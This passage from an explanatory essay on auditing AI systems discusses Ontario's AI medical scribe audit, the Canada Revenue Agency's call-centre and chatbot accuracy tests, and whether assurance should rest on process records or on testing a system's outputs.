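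Supply Ontario had the results but gave them little weight. Accuracy was worth 20 of 530 points, or 4 per cent, while a presence in Ontario was worth 30 per cent. A supplier needed 371 points in total, but there was no minimum for accuracy, so a supplier could score zero on accuracy and still be approved. The approved suppliers averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

The figures count suppliers with at least one error, and two recordings are too few to estimate how often any one system errs. The suppliers also produced the notes on their own premises. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but the auditor points out that they could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result. The systems may therefore have been worse than the test suggests.

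Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* reports the responsible minister's reply that the errors occurred in testing, not in medical appointments. That is correct, but the province approved the systems after seeing those errors. Guidance tells doctors to check each note before using it, but the software does not require them to confirm that they have. The audit did not measure how many errors doctors miss. Participants in a discussion summarised by the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian research institute, noted that the findings apply to tools in use up to summer 2025 and that such tools need regular retesting.

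### Tax answers from people and chatbots

For *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), the Auditor General of Canada tested human agents in much the same way, with 167 calls to the tax agency between February and May 2025. The agents answered general questions about individual taxes accurately only 17 per cent of the time, and questions about business taxes or benefits just over 54 per cent of the time. Accuracy made up less than 9 per cent of an agent's performance score, a low weight like the 4 per cent in Ontario.

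The auditors also put six questions to Charlie, the agency's chatbot, which answered two correctly. Other public AI tools answered five of the six correctly, according to the audit as quoted in a parliamentary committee transcript on openparliament.ca. The Auditor General, Karen Hogan, explained there that Charlie held only general information on personal income tax, but some of the questions were about business taxes. With only six questions, two correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 4 and 78 per cent.

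Charlie chose its replies from prepared scripts instead of generating them (CFJC Today, 2025), so the result is weak evidence about language models. The agency was already testing a generative chatbot, which it told Parliament would soon draw on more than 18,000 web pages instead of 6,000 (Canada Revenue Agency, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)*, 2025). The human results may be more useful to other auditors because they provide a standard of comparison. An assistant that gets one answer in ten wrong looks poor on its own, but much better when compared with staff who get most answers wrong.

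### Process records or tested outputs?

Auditors and their advisers disagree about whether assurance should rely mainly on records of how a system works or on tests of its output. EY, an accounting firm that sells advice on the subject, reads COSO's guidance as a shift from only validating the final output towards gathering real-time evidence of how AI shapes judgements.

The best argument for process records is that a test of outputs covers only the past. If the provider changes the model on 2 October, the 400 regraded answers from September lose much of their value. A control that requires the bank to retest every new model before release would still protect customers. A sample may also miss a rare but serious error. And some questions have no agreed correct answer. Competent loan officers may disagree about whether a mortgage suits a couple with irregular incomes, but an auditor can still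 check whether the assistant considered both incomes and applied the bank's lending rules.

Supporters of output testing can point to Ontario, where a test using two recordings and a few clinicians revealed that 12 systems wrote down the wrong drug. Eleven of the 20 approved suppliers had provided no outside audit report or certificate on their security, and the province accepted their own declarations instead. Doctors writing in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* consider this reliance on suppliers' unverified information the audit's most significant finding. But even a full set of security certificates would not have revealed the drug errors. Output tests also work on a rented model without the provider's help, and an operator cannot pass them by producing more documents.

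COSO asks for traceability, but it also regards AI outputs as claims that controls should validate, so EY's reading of it is one-sided. COSO lists five ways to obtain assurance: human review, tests on selected cases, comparison between models, continuous monitoring of outputs, and independent validation. All five can involve checking outputs.

Financial-statement auditors settled a similar dispute long ago by using both kinds of evidence. They test a company's controls, and the weaker the controls are, the more figures they check directly. US standards require some direct checking of every significant account, however good the controls are. They also require tests of controls where direct checks alone cannot provide enough evidence. This work may expand as companies use more AI in accounting. KPMG (2026), another firm that would profit from the extra work, quotes its US head of audit as saying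 that auditors will have to give assurance over the AI systems behind financial statements as well as over the statements.

The same approach works for the mortgage assistant. For repayment sums, the policy and the ledger determine the right answer, so an auditor should rely mainly on regrading and can regrade more answers if the traces have gaps. More grading helps less for advice on whether a mortgage suits a customer, because the auditor needs to know which facts and rules the assistant used, and a larger sample cannot replace a missing record of them.
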